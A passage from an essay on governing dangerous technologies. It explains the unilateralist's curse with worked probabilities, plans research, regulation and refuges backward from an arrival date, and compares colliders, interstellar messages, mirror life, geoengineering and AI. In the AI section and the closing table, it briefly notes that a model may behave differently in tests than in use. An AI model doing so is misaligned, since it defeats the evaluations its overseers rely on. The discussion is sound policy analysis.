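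All these plans assume that somebody controls the pace. If many people can act alone, the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It affects people who all want what is best for everybody but disagree about what that is.

Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody makes one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person acts is:

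1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten people and a 5 per cent chance each, this is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If ten careful people each decide independently and are right 95 per cent of the time, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will do the harmful thing. The chance rises to 64 per cent with 20 people and 92 per cent with 50. To keep it at 5 per cent for a group of ten, each person's chance of a mistake would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

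Real mistakes are rarely independent. If all ten people relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts by mistake would be only 5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent but five of the ten promise to hold back, the chance falls from 40 to about 23 per cent. It may fall by less in practice, because the people who refuse to promise are likely to be the most optimistic.

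Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, although sometimes publishing the evidence is the dangerous act. They can also allow for the curse by asking what they should believe if everybody else had considered the act and decided against it. Or they can agree to follow a group decision, such as a vote. If six of the ten people had to approve an act, and each still had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a harmful decision would fall from 40 per cent to about three in a million. Bostrom and colleagues cite the halt to gene-splicing in 1974 as a case where scientists avoided the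 curse by waiting for a joint decision.

The curse can also work in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a decision. If ten governments all had to agree before a moratorium ended, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, a harmless technology would have about a 40 per cent chance of staying banned. Governments that set up a moratorium should therefore avoid giving every member a veto over ending it.

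Critics say that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so hostile to independent thinkers that the curse may have been a useful counterweight.

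The historical record is also a poor guide to harms that a society cannot recover from. Societies could tolerate rebels and inventors because they survived the mistakes that some of them made.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. A hypothetical catastrophic risk usually involves all three, and he names future AI as an example.

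The curse therefore affects the order of the steps. If only one laboratory can build something, it can finish its research before anyone writes rules, but if ten can, they need at least a temporary agreement during the research.

### Working back from the arrival date

Suppose a possibly dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years. Research to find out whether the danger is real takes 5 years, writing and passing regulations takes 3, and building a self-sufficient refuge takes 50. Taking these steps in turn gives the following timetable:

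| Step | Starts | Finishes | Latest start to be ready by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Now | Year 5 | Year 2, if regulation has to wait for the results |
| Regulation | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 7 |
| Refuge | Year 8 | Year 58 | 40 years ago |

The research and the regulations are ready with two years to spare, but the refuge is 48 years late. Waiting for the research accounts for five of those years and waiting for the regulations accounts for three, so even if work on the refuge started today, it would still be 40 years late.

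There are only a few ways to deal with that gap. People could delay the technology until year 50, which would require a 40-year moratorium that everybody obeyed. They could build something less ambitious, such as a stocked bunker, if it would help against this danger. Or they could begin the refuge now because it might protect against other dangers, and accept that it will probably be too late for this one. If none of these is possible, they should put their effort into prevention.

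The two spare years may also be too few, because nobody knows exactly when a technology will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between year 5 and year 15. Research followed by regulation takes 8 years, so there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology arrives first. If officials draft the rules while the scientists work, the research and the rules are both ready by year 5, so the technology can't arrive before them.

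Drafting early wastes effort if the danger turns out not to exist, but the waste is small. Suppose it costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 1,000,000, and a real danger is certain to cause the disaster if the rules are late. Drafting early is then worthwhile whenever:

0.3 × *q* × 1,000,000 > 1

where *q* is the chance that the danger is real. That means any *q* above about one in 300,000. The same reasoning would not justify putting the rules into force, since a ban or a heavy restriction costs far more than a draft.

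In this example, three things therefore have to begin before anyone has confirmed the risk. One is the refuge, if people want it. Another is the slow part of regulation, which includes drafting rules, training inspectors and giving an authority the legal power to stop the activity. The third is a temporary limit on the most dangerous uses, in case the technology arrives before the research is finished. Full regulation and any permanent ban can wait for the research results.

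### The order in five cases

Colliders come closest to satisfying the assumptions behind the strict order. They take years to build and few organisations can afford one, so there is time to investigate before switching one on. The main doubt is whether a finding of safety can be trusted, so physicists need independent arguments and a new review for each large increase in energy.

Messages to the stars are at the other extreme. The transmitters already exist, and research on Earth may never reveal how another civilisation would respond, so a limit on unusually powerful transmissions has to come before we know the answer. Sending the messages gradually would also do little good, since a single one might be enough to cause a catastrophe and nobody can call it back.

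People have time to make rules before anyone can build a mirror organism. But tests on separate molecules can't fully show that a living mirror bacterium would be safe, so a ban on building one should come first and stay in place while the research continues.

Geoengineering is an obvious case of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet, where 19 decide against it and one goes ahead. Armstrong doubts that a single city would start such a project over the world's objections, because governments are used to negotiating about shared problems. But a country suffering a severe heatwave might be less patient. An adaptive speed limit suits this danger fairly well, because the harm would probably grow with the amount of spraying. Any increase would have to be slow enough for people to measure its effects.

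AI is the hardest case for the strict order. The technology is already in use and improving quickly, several companies and countries are competing, and a model may behave differently in a test than it does in use. People therefore have to investigate, test and regulate at the same time. A speed limit would help against harms that give some warning and grow with the technology's abilities, but it might not prevent an irreversible first mistake.

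| | Is there time? | Can people study the danger before it can strike? | Can someone restrain everybody? | Can people trust an all-clear? | Order that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliders | Yes | Mostly, through theory and evidence from nature | Yes | Only with independent arguments | Investigate, then decide, then switch on; repeat for much higher energies |
| Messages to the stars | No | Probably not | Only for powerful transmitters | No | Limit powerful transmissions now; listen and study in the meantime |
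| Mirror life | Yes, for now | Partly, by testing separate molecules | Perhaps, if rules come early | Not for a whole organism | Prohibit first; study the parts and prepare defences at the same time |
| Geoengineering | Uncertain | Partly, through models, eruptions and small trials | Doubtful | Not for regional rainfall | Negotiate and research together; then increase slowly, if at all |
| AI | Doubtful | Partly, but tests can leak or mislead | Not at present | No | Research, test and regulate at once; cap the pace and adjust it with the evidence |
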